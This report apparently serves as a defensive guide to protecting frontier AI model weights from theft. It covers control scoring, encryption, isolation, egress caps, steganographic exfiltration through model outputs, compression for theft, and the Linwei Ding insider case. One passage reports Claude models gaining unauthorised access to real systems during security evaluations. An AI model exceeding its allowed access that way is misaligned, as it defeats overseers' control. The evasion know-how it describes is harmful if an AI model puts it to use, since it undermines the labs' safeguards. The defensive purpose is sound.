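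Repair times can matter as much as the quality of the product. The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* has a formula for the chance that a control is in working order on a given day:

reliability = (1 − faults per year ÷ 365)^(days each fault lasts)

One fault a year that lasts 36 days gives about 91%. If someone fixes it in 7 days, the figure rises to 98%.

The same document works through a hypothetical example in which a company puts a filter in front of an important website. The filter breaks twice a year and stays broken for 45 days on average, because staff check it only every 90 days. The formula gives a reliability of 78%, so the yearly chance of a breach falls from 10% to about 2%. Assuming a breach costs $10 million, the filter saves about $800,000 a year. The calculation assumes that the filter stops every attack unless it is broken, when it stops none. The FAIR Institute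 concedes that real filters do less well against highly sophisticated attackers, the attackers a frontier lab worries about most.

The lab's transfer limit on path A covers nine of ten exits, so its coverage is 0.9. The lab estimates its strength at 0.6, since a patient group of attackers may find a way to make an export look routine. The limit was working on 340 of 365 days, so its share of time working is 0.93. The score is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.93 = 0.50.

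Multiplying in this way assumes that the attacker arrives at a random place and time. The FAIR Institute warns against the common mistake of concluding that an organisation is 50% susceptible to an attack because half of its systems have the relevant control. If five of ten systems lack the control and an attacker tries three at random, the chance of hitting at least one unprotected system is 92%. An attacker who knows which five lack the control will hit one every time.

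The lab assumes that the outsiders on path A can't tell which exit the device doesn't watch. A training engineer might well know, so the same device gets a lower score on path B. The share of time the device works is also irrelevant against an attacker who can wait for the next 25-day gap. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), MITRE's framework for securing systems that use AI, similarly finds that guidance for assessing a single control often differs between parts of a system. The lab therefore scores each control separately for each path, and draws any gap that an attacker could find as a new branch of the attack tree.

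### Detection and the time limit on a response

An alarm doesn't stop a theft unless someone acts on it before the export finishes. In FAIR-CAM, several things all have to go right. The system must record the activity, someone or something must review the record and recognise the activity as abnormal, and the response must cut the attacker off in time. If any of these fails, the others are worth nothing for preventing the loss. The lab writes this as:

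detection score = P(recorded) × P(recognised | recorded) × P(stopped in time | recognised)

The last factor depends on what the FAIR Institute calls event velocity, the time from the first compromise until the maximum loss is certain. The lab considers only the export here and scores alarms at earlier steps separately.

A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second needs about 4.4 hours to move 2 TB. Suppose the staff need two hours to cut the connection once they notice something. They then have to notice within the first 2.4 hours. The table gives the chance that they stop the export in time, if they recognise it at their first review after it starts:

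| Export | Time it takes | Hourly review | Daily review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB at 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 100% | 10% |
| 0.5 TB at 1 gigabit per second | 1.1 hours | 0% | 0% |
| 2 TB at 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 0% | 0% |

If the system records 90% of exports and the reviewers recognise 80% of those, the detection score for the first row is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 with hourly reviews and 0.07 with daily ones. The second row uses the size of the rounded copy the lab found on a researcher's workstation. Even if staff noticed at once, a thief copying that file would finish before they could react. If the lab cut its response time from two hours to ten minutes, hourly reviews would be soon enough 94% of the time.

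The attacker can also send the file more slowly. This gives the defenders more time, but it may make the export look more like ordinary traffic, which would lower the chance of recognising it. The team therefore can't adjust one factor and assume the others stay the same.

A lab still learns of a theft from an alarm that goes off after the weights are gone, which would matter to a state that wanted to keep the theft secret. The lab records this as a separate benefit because it does not help prevent the theft.

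### Combining layers on path A

The team considers three controls for path A: hardware security keys for logging in, a second person's approval before the key-management service releases a decryption key, and the transfer limit. It scores them 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. As with the steps of a path, each score assumes that the attacker has already got past the earlier controls. An attack that would otherwise have succeeded gets past all three with a chance of:

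(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

Path A had a 31.5% chance of success before the controls, so it now has 0.315 × 0.03 = 0.9%.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several controls assumes that they fail independently. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident in which safety mechanisms did not fail independently. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation. If each mechanism had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing (an invented figure), an engineer who assumed independence would have estimated the chance of those three all failing at one in a million.

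Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The example lab's three controls all rely on its identity system, the central service that keeps track of who each employee is and what they may do. An intruder who took over that system could pass for the employee, the second approver and the engineer who is allowed to lift the transfer limit. The team gives this a 10% chance. In that case nothing stops the attacker, and in the other 90% the controls work as scored:

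0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127

The path's chance is then 0.315 × 0.127 = 4.0%, more than four times the first answer. This assumes that the scores describe how the controls perform when the identity system is sound. If the team had already lowered the scores to allow for the identity system failing, the calculation would count part of that effect twice, and the corrected chance would be 3.5%.

Reducing the chance of a common-cause failure can help more than adding another layer. Suppose the lab adds a fourth control with a score of 0.9 that relies on the same identity system. The path's chance falls only to 3.2%, and adding more layers of this kind could not bring it below 0.1 × 0.315 = 3.15%. If the lab instead halves the chance of the common-cause failure to 5%, for instance by running the approvals on a separate system, the three original controls bring the path's chance down to 2.5%.

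Common causes can be less dramatic than a captured identity system. *Control Physiology* (2026) describes a simulation of a ransomware attack on a hospital, run 1,000 times, in which controls degrade over time and staff have limited hours to repair them. The controls' effectiveness differed by about 17% from what FAIR-CAM's formula predicts, because changes from outside the hospital affected several controls at once. The gap disappeared when all the faults originated inside the hospital. The simulation also included checks that keep other controls working, and when one of these checks deteriorated, faults built up unnoticed in every control it covered. These results come from a simulation, so they don't show how large the effect is in real hospitals or at an AI lab, but they show how scoring each control separately can leave it out.

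Layered controls also can't stop an attack step that none of them covers. *COHORT* (2026) reports tests in which researchers replayed attacks on emulated networks after adding defences. As they added more defences, the combined effectiveness levelled off at 39% to 52%, depending on how they grouped the results. The paper suggests that no single control on a machine or the network covered any of the remaining attack steps.

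### Why averages mislead

A manager with three paths and a dozen controls will probably want a single number. The obvious candidate is the average score, but two very different sets of defences can have the same average. Suppose the lab can either protect paths A and B very well and leave path C alone, or spread its protection evenly:

| | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C | Mean score | Attacker tries every path | Attacker chooses the easiest path |
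|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven protection | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.633 | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Even protection | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 24.7% | 11.6% |

Uneven protection reduces the chances of success on paths A, B and C from 31.5%, 27% and 15% to 1.6%, 1.4% and 15%. An attacker who tries only the easiest path, C, has a 15% chance of success. One who tries all three has a 1 − 0.984 × 0.987 × 0.85 = 17.5% chance, assuming the outcomes are independent. Even protection reduces the chances to 11.6%, 9.9% and 5.5%. An attacker who tries only the easiest path is then less likely to succeed than under uneven protection, but one who tries all three is more likely to.

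Uneven protection is therefore better against an attacker who tries every path, while even protection is better against one who gets a single attempt and knows which path to choose. The mean doesn't reflect this difference. Weighting the most dangerous paths more heavily doesn't fix this, because the weighted mean would be 0.76 for the uneven plan and 0.633 for the even one, so the uneven plan would score higher whichever attacker the lab faced.

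Averages are even harder to interpret when the scores measure different things. The FAIR Institute cites a widely used NIST framework that puts detecting malicious software and searching for software flaws in the same category. Detecting malicious software reveals an attack in progress, while searching for flaws reveals a weakness someone might exploit later. Organisations routinely combine the two scores, along with many others, into one total.

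The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Measuring Threat-Informed Defense* averages the scores within each of several areas of a security programme, then takes a weighted sum across the areas. The paper describes the formula as reflecting "best engineering judgment" and not meant to be extremely precise. A newer version, *Measure Threat Informed Defense*, grades each part of the programme by maturity, starting with an "Initial" level at which staff improvise and write little down. An organisation can use these grades to see whether its habits are improving, but they don't give the chance of stopping a thief.

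The example lab's managers get three lines in a report, which give the chance of success for each path, the combined chance and the name of the easiest path. Someone who reads only the last line will still know which path to look at.

### Ranges, sensitivity and evidence

All of these scores are guesses to some degree, so the team gives each a range as well as a central figure. The FAIR Institute distinguishes accuracy from precision. "Between 0.2 and 0.7" is accurate if the true value lies in that range, while "0.537" is precise but may be wrong. A range can also be too wide to be useful, such as "between 0 and 1", which is accurate for every score.

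The team then tests sensitivity by moving one estimate at a time to each end of its range and recalculating the chance for path A. The central estimate of that chance is 4.0%.

| Estimate | Central value | Range | Path A at the worst end | Path A at the best end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security keys | 0.8 | 0.6–0.9 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Second approval | 0.7 | 0.5–0.85 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Transfer limit | 0.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 4.5% | 3.7% |
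| Common-cause failure | 10% | 3–25% | 8.6% | 1.9% |

It hardly matters whether the security keys score 0.8 or 0.85, so the team should spend its time finding out how hard the identity system is to take over. Path A has a 12% chance if every estimate is at the worst end of its range, and a 1% chance if every estimate is at the best end. Both extremes are unlikely if the errors are unrelated, but a team that overrates one control may well overrate them all. These figures don't include the uncertainty in the original 31.5%.

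Each score also needs a record of where it came from. Here is the lab's entry for the transfer limit on path A:

| Part of the score | Value | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.9 | None | Network records and a physical inspection of all ten exits |
| Strength | 0.6 | 0.3–0.8 | One internal exercise and the estimates of two specialists |
| Share of time working | 0.93 | 0.85–0.95 | The device's logs for the past year |

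Multiplying the low ends gives 0.23 and multiplying the high ends gives 0.68, which round to the range of 0.2 to 0.7. The entry also lists the attacker, the person who made the estimate, the date, and any change that would make the score outdated, such as a new network exit.

NIST's three assessment methods (examining, interviewing and testing) support different parts of the score. An assessor who examines a purchase order or a policy learns that the lab meant to have the control. Interviews can reveal undocumented habits, such as switching the device off before a busy weekend. Strength is hard to judge without a test, and a test in which somebody tries to get around the device is stronger evidence than one that checks whether it blocks a large file. Ross and Pillitteri call the result an assurance case, a body of evidence arranged into an argument that a claim about a system is true. With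 this record, an outsider can dispute the 0.6 without rejecting the whole model, and the lab knows which entries to revise after a test.

### The dispute over numbers

Many security specialists distrust figures like these, with good reason. An estimate of 4.0% can look like a measurement. People who copy it into a presentation tend to leave out the range of 1% to 12%, and are even more likely to leave out the assumptions behind it. Telling a board of directors "We don't know, but the identity system worries us" might give them a more honest picture.

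Data are also scarce. *COHORT* shows that researchers can measure some controls by experiment, and that the differences can be large. Restricting which programs may run succeeded in 82.1% of 39 cases, and tightening the settings of individual machines succeeded in 63.3% of 341. Filtering traffic at network devices succeeded in only 5.8% of 139, perhaps partly because the defences had to leave certain connections working. Inspecting the content of network traffic succeeded in one of only 11 cases, so by the usual statistical calculation the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. Even the larger samples come from emulated networks, and no lab can test its controls against repeated real thefts by a criminal syndicate.

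Attackers also adapt, which is probably the most serious difficulty. A replayed attack repeats the same steps whatever the defender has changed, but a real intruder who meets a transfer limit may look for another exit, recruit an employee or wait. A score based on past attacks can therefore start to go out of date as soon as attackers learn about the control, and a strong control on one path may send them to another.

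Defenders of quantification reply that the lab has to choose between controls anyway. If it buys the transfer limit and postpones the separate approval system, it implicitly treats the limit as better value for money, even without writing down a number. Estimates based on sparse data need wide ranges, and the FAIR Institute argues that executives trust a realistic range more than an impossibly exact figure. To account for attackers adapting, the team can score a control against an attacker who knows about it and recalculate every attack path after each change.

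The reply is less convincing on whether the numbers are accurate. The FAIR Institute, which promotes and licenses its own model, acknowledges that data for some controls may be hard to find and recommends calibrated estimates. These come from people who have practised until, for example, 90% of their 90% ranges contain the true value. The institute says this would still be a significant improvement on current methods, but its overview includes no study showing that. *Control Physiology* describes the framework as having remained theoretical until then. Calibration also depends on feedback. At the end of the year, an engineer can check an estimate of how many days a device would be out of order, but may never learn whether an estimate of the chance that an intelligence service will get past it was accurate.

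The critics are right that nobody should treat the example lab's 4.0% as a forecast. Comparisons between options are more reliable, because many of the uncertain figures affect both options. For example, the original 31.5% for path A does not affect whether the lab should add a fourth control or halve the chance of a common-cause failure. With the three current scores, halving that chance is better if it is now above about 5%, and adding the fourth control is better if it is below. The team's range of 3% to 25% includes values on both sides of 5%, so the team should ask a specialist to examine the identity system before spending money on either option.

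## Controls against theft from outside

An outsider can steal the weights from a disk, in transit between machines or while a chip is using them, and each case calls for different controls. The example lab's team follows a checkpoint from the store to the inference fleet and asks at each stop which step of an attack path a control would make harder.

### Fewer copies

Deleting copies of the weights affects the middle step of path A, in which an intruder widens stolen access until it covers the weights. How well the lab guards each copy matters more than the number of copies. The 60 copies in the inference fleet's memory share the same defences, so removing ten would hardly change an attacker's chances. But deleting the poorly guarded 4-bit copy on a researcher's workstation removed a whole branch of the attack tree.

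Deleted copies of the weights tend to reappear, for instance when backup software duplicates whatever it finds. So a written rule against extra copies is poor evidence for a high score, and a repeated search of every drive is better evidence. The lab can test the search by hiding 20 dummy weight files in the sorts of places where real copies have turned up and counting how many the search finds. If it finds all 20, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of such files.

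### Encryption and custody of the keys

Encryption makes a checkpoint unreadable without a key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Someone who steals a disk or a backup, or taps a network cable, gets nothing usable. The lab then has to guard the key instead of 2 TB of data.

Encrypting a checkpoint is worthwhile only if the key is much better protected than the file. The example lab keeps a master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request but never reveals them. Each checkpoint has its own key, which the lab stores only in a form that the module can unlock. When a training machine needs a checkpoint, the key-management service checks the machine's identity and asks the module to unlock that checkpoint's key. An intruder who steals that key can open only that checkpoint.

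Encrypting stored checkpoints doesn't stop an intruder who controls a machine that the key service trusts, because the intruder can request the key in the normal way. The same encryption might score 0.99 against a stolen disk and close to 0 against someone with administrator rights on the training cluster. A certificate for the encryption product wouldn't reveal this difference. The lab learns more by giving a tester administrator rights on the checkpoint store, but not on the key service, and seeing whether the tester can read any checkpoint. A high score would also require logs that account for every released key, and a search for keys that engineers have pasted into scripts.

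The weights cross networks that the lab doesn't own on their way to the three inference sites. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, to guard against a common-cause failure. If each product has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can exploit, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. With two devices of the same model, it would still be 1%. The draft also requires encryption on the links between chips inside a cluster, where an attacker with physical access could otherwise listen in.

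### Narrow interfaces

Most people and programs that use a model need its answers rather than its weights. The lab can give them a service that takes a prompt and returns text, without access to the weights. Suppose 45 of its 60 researchers only run experiments by prompting. If they use this service, an outsider who steals one of their passwords can get the model's answers but would need another way to reach the weights.

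An interface that exchanges only text has few operations to check, while one that lets researchers run their own programs on the same machine allows an almost unlimited number. Many real interfaces fall between these and have features that look harmless, such as an error report that includes part of the machine's memory. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of composition attacks, in which someone extracts data by combining operations that are each allowed. They write that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this, so a lab can't show that an interface is safe by checking its operations one at a time.

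To justify a high score, the team would want a complete list of the operations and a test in which people who have read the source code try to extract even a small part of the weights. The control doesn't cover the interpretability researchers, who still have to read the weights directly, so their accounts remain a separate branch of the tree.

### Isolation and Weight Enclaves

Cutting a system's network connections to the outside makes the first and last steps of an attack path harder, because an attacker can't log in remotely or send the weights out. The SL5 draft applies this isolation twice. The network for developing a model and using it internally has no external connections. Inside that network, the Weight Enclaves hold the systems that read the weights, and run only software that the lab has tested and signed. This design suits a lab that uses its best model mainly in-house, but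 it could not serve the example lab's customers, because the public can't reach any part of the network.

Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly by network. The draft's rule that large transfers go by physical media hampers training across several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging the changes that each has calculated for the weights. The main obstacle is delay, since ordinary training combines these changes after every step, many times a day, while a daily courier allows only one exchange. Volume is a smaller problem. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, a full set of changes is 2 TB, and delivering that much every day matches a continuous 185 megabit per second connection. Thiergart and colleagues make one suggestion, which they call speculative, of using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at several sites that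 share their updates by courier once a day. They also ask for evidence on whether long-distance links can be made safe enough to replace the courier.

Isolation fails when somebody overlooks a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, after a misconfiguration in another company's test environment had given them internet access. The incidents did not involve weight theft, but a team that relied on the description of the environment would have given its isolation a high score. Better evidence would come from programs that constantly try to reach the internet from every kind of machine in the enclave, and from a physical check of the cables.

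Isolation also slows work down, and developers have been inconsistent about how much they can tolerate. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By its roadmap update of 19 October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It also planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put little effort into physical security to match, so the prototypes are better evidence of how much isolation slows work than of how well it protects weights.

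### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect weights while a chip is using them, because the chip has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use. The hardware sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the operating system, administrators and the rest of the machine cannot read. The hardware also signs a statement of which software is running there, a process called attestation. The key-management service can then withhold a key unless the statement shows an approved version of the software.

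This makes it harder to widen access on path A. An intruder with administrator rights on a server can no longer request the key and copy the decrypted weights from memory. The example lab would benefit most on its rented inference fleet, where the cloud provider's administrators control the machines.

More than 20 leaders and experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the priorities in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026). The agenda describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Chips from different makers have no common attestation standard, and engineers lack tools for monitoring a system whose contents they are not allowed to see. Current projects also focus on inference, although training handles equally sensitive files.

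The chips' security also has gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. An attacker who defeats that processor's protection could undermine the AI chip's as well. Under the draft, the AI chip itself would block access from the rest of the server. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, which a state might well attempt.

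Thiergart and colleagues see two promising directions. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the main processor from the parts that have to be trusted and checks that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, a lab could restrict the chip to combined operations that the lab has already checked for leaks. This would not require the chip maker's help but might make the system more complicated to build. New hardware features take years, so a lab that wants them has to approach suppliers while the chips are still being designed.

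Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in February 2026 the company listed a study of using confidential computing throughout model development as a candidate for its ambitious security research. In April it chose two other projects instead. Anthropic has not necessarily abandoned confidential computing, but full use from training to deployment is probably not close.

The example lab would accept a high score against a criminal group if the key service required attestation from every machine that reads the weights, blocked a machine with altered software, and kept out a tester with full administrator rights on the server. Exempting any machines for urgent repairs would lower the coverage. The score against a state with access to the building would have to be much lower, because the manufacturers don't claim that their hardware resists an attacker with physical access.

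Gekker and colleagues propose a more drastic solution, a secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside one sealed boundary. Today's protected environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. The weights would be stored in a part of memory that the lab could write to only once, and fixed circuits would keep them out of the part that handles prompts and answers.

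No such device exists yet. Gekker and colleagues think a complete one is probably several years away, and cite estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance against states alone. They suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss. The accelerator they describe would only run models, so checkpoints would still need other protection during training. The example lab doesn't score the module because it can't buy one.

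### Capping the outgoing data

The controls described so far are meant to keep an intruder from reading the weights. If they fail, a limit on outgoing data still helps because the file is so large. The 2 TB file takes 4.4 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, but 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among the more than 100 security controls in its ASL-3 protections. These egress controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, and security software can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had compromised much of the company's network would find it very difficult to finish before being detected. It also found that setting limits forced it to work out what data were leaving and why. The October 2026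 roadmap doesn't report any progress on these limits, but Anthropic redacts the public version, partly to avoid informing attackers, so the omission is only weak evidence about whether there has been progress.

The SL5 draft goes further by requiring hardware that physically limits how much data can be sent out. Unlike an alarm, this cap works even if nobody detects the theft. The draft doesn't give a figure for the cap, but leaves each organisation to calculate one from the size of its model and the attackers it expects. It lists specific thresholds among its open questions.

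A thief can respond by making the file smaller. Rounding the weights to 4 bits per parameter cuts the transfer time from 185 days to 46. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that a thief may be able to go much further. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. The researchers grouped similar weights, replaced each group with entries from a short list of typical values, and then compressed the remaining errors the same way.

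Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter, about a fourteenth of its size at 16 bits. They then retrained it on 1 billion tokens, compared with the 7 trillion used to build the model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 1.6% lower than before compression. A randomly initialised model given the same retraining did no better than guessing, which would score 25%, so the ability came from the compressed weights. Qwen2-7B reached 48.5% on the exam at 1.52 bits after a shorter retraining, against 34% for a leading rival method.

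These models are more than a hundred times smaller than the example lab's. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, and suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. That estimate rests on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, which is weaker evidence than testing a repaired model. The example lab nevertheless includes 1.15 bits in its calculations:

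| Form of the weights | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 32 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 5.8 days | 185 days |
| 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 1.4 days | 46 days |
| 1.15 bits | 0.14 TB | 19 minutes | 10 hours | 13 days |

Brown and colleagues turn such times into probabilities with a simple formula, in which *p* is the chance of detection each day and *T* is the number of days:

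chance of finishing undetected = (1 − *p*)^*T*

Suppose the lab has a 1% chance of detecting the intruder each day. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief sending the full file has a 16% chance of finishing. The chance rises to 63% with the 4-bit file and 88% with the smallest file. The same cap therefore scores 0.84, 0.37 or 0.12, depending on how well the thief compresses the file. A developer that reports only the 0.84 is assuming that the thief won't compress it at all.

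### How much traffic the service needs

The middle speed column in the table is based on the bandwidth the lab needs to serve its own customers. If the service sends 1 million tokens a second at 4 bytes each, it needs 4 megabytes, or 32 megabits, per second. The lab can't set a lower cap without cutting customers off, but at that rate a thief could send out a full copy of the weights in under six days, or a well-compressed copy overnight. Adding pictures, speech and video would require a higher cap, because they need far more bandwidth than text.

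The cap also has to apply to the total data sent by all servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. A per-server limit that looked strict could still let the attacker take all the weights this way.

The training data centre has no customers and normally sends out only results, logs and sample outputs. The example lab can therefore cap outgoing data there at 1 megabit per second and use the looser cap at the inference sites. New versions of the model then have to reach those sites on encrypted drives, because if engineers lifted the cap for each delivery, an intruder could wait for the next one. Thiergart and colleagues suggest further reducing the data that leaves enclaves by summarising results and removing the model's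 written reasoning from answers. They acknowledge that the approach depends on the weights being much larger than the necessary output. A small model with many users would need a different defence.

For a high score, the lab would have to measure the maximum speed at which data can leave through each exit while testers with full control of the machines inside try to exceed the cap. The device that enforces the cap should also be independent of the identity system. Even a perfect cap would not prevent someone from physically carrying out a drive containing the weights.

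### Data hidden in ordinary answers

Even if the lab blocks everything except proper answers to customers, an intruder on an inference server can hide pieces of the weights in those answers and collect them through customer accounts. Hiding data in ordinary-looking messages is called steganography. Filters for strings of numbers or strange wording are easy to evade, because the intruder can encode the data in the choice between equally natural words.

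Rinberg and colleagues' defence relies on reproducing a model's choices. A model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate checking server with the same weights, prompt and seed can calculate which token the model should have produced. Because chips differ slightly in how they do arithmetic, two tokens are sometimes so close that an uncompromised server could have produced either. The thief can hide data undetected only in these near-ties.

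On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the check left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data, which would slow theft more than 200-fold. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends 1 TB a day would take over 200 days instead of one. If the thief first compressed the model fourteen-fold, the theft would take about two weeks. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract but as 0.01% in its list of contributions, a hundredfold difference that would greatly affect how many false alarms staff had to answer.

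Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because a model can process existing text 3 to 10 times as fast as it generates new text. But the checking server also needs a copy of the weights, which the lab would have to isolate at least as well as the servers that generate answers.

A statistical test repeated after every response will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) introduces a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however long it runs. Across four models, the test quickly caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 responses.

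At 0.03 bits per token, even an attacker who could read every answer from the lab's service would need about 444 days to collect the 0.14 TB file. A 32-byte encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers, and an attacker who already had an encrypted backup would need only that key to read it. The example lab therefore makes sure that a key on an inference server opens only the copy running there, and that no backup uses the same key.

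Anthropic has a prototype on its production systems that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far detected one harmless glitch. The company says it aims to detect tampering with its models. The same kind of check could limit data hidden in outputs, but Anthropic has not published figures for how much would still get through.

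Forensic watermarks are small changes that a developer makes to the weights so that a stolen copy can be identified later. Brown and colleagues found them cheap and reasonably robust. Watermarks could help investigators trace the source of a leak, but the thief would already have the model, so they add nothing to the score for preventing theft.

### Copying a model through its answers

Every control above protects the weights file, but a company can distil a model without touching that file. The example lab's transfer cap does not distinguish such a company from any other large customer. Encryption, enclaves and even a perfect secure weight module would not hinder it. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses of AI.

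Brown and colleagues note that models distilled from queries alone typically perform significantly worse than the models they copy. But a rival may need only some of the original model's abilities, and a developer that sells its model's answers can't withhold all of those answers.

Model extraction is easier to restrict, because an API that returns less numerical detail gives an attacker less to work with. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the few most likely tokens instead of the full list of probabilities, adding calibrated noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. They say that decades of cryptographic research made hardware security modules safe to use, and that no equivalent research exists for AI inference.

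Withholding the model's written reasoning and limiting each account's requests would also slow a distiller, but would make the model somewhat less useful to honest customers. A determined company can spread its requests over many accounts, so the lab would want to see its monitoring catch a simulated campaign of this kind before giving the monitoring more than a low score. The team adds extraction to the attack tree because it could yield real weights. It records distillation as a separate risk with its own estimates, because a distiller could copy much of what the model can do even if the lab reduced the chance of weight theft almost to zero.

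## Controls against misuse by insiders

Hardware security keys scored 0.8 against the outsiders on path A, but they score 0 on path B because a recruited training engineer has a valid key and a good reason to be on the training cluster. The example lab therefore needs controls that limit what authorized users can do or record what they do.

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve substantial effort. RAND adds that the threat extends beyond bribery, extortion and the other attack vectors it classes as human intelligence. An employee can also make an unprotected copy of the weights or connect a device in the server room.

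### Five kinds of insider

The team had already separated employees acting alone from employees working for someone else. It now divides them further, because different controls work against each kind:

| Insider | Example | Main STRIDE threats | What authentication does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless employee | Leaves a checkpoint on a shared drive | Information disclosure | Nothing, if the drive is open to everyone |
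| Disgruntled employee | Copies a checkpoint before resigning and deletes the record | Information disclosure, tampering, repudiation | Links the login to a name |
| Recruited or coerced employee | Copies a checkpoint for someone who pays or threatens them | Information disclosure, repudiation | Links the login to a name |
| Planted candidate | Gets a job under false pretences and waits for access | Spoofing during recruitment, then information disclosure | Confirms the false identity every morning |
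| Outsider using an employee's account | Logs in with stolen credentials | Spoofing, elevation of privilege | Can stop the attack |

Only the last of these is mainly a login problem, and path A covers it. But RAND points out that measures against insiders also hinder outsiders who pose as insiders, so the same spending gives the lab some protection on both paths.

Safe default settings protect against a careless employee better than threats of punishment do. A disgruntled employee may decide not to steal the weights if they expect the lab to trace the copy. A coerced employee may want to refuse but be afraid to. If the lab requires two people to release a checkpoint, that employee can truthfully tell the extortionist that they can't do it alone.

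### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he worked on software for the company's AI data centres, and Google authorised him to read confidential files about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them. On 21 May 2022 he started uploading such files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied material into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files.

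In June 2022, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and attended meetings with Rongshu's investors. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and he did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

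Google detected a further upload, to another personal account, in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy, but did not mention the earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Around 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the year of uploads, 587 days after the first one.

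The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. That means he did so after signing the statement that he had deleted them.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, and the judge found insufficient evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he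 would.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft.

The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has appealed the dismissal of the espionage charges. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding has appealed his conviction. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies.

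### What failed at Google

The indictment describes Google's security in some detail. Prosecutors had to show that the company took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, so the description is probably favourable.

| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Access only for staff whose work required it | Ding's work required it |
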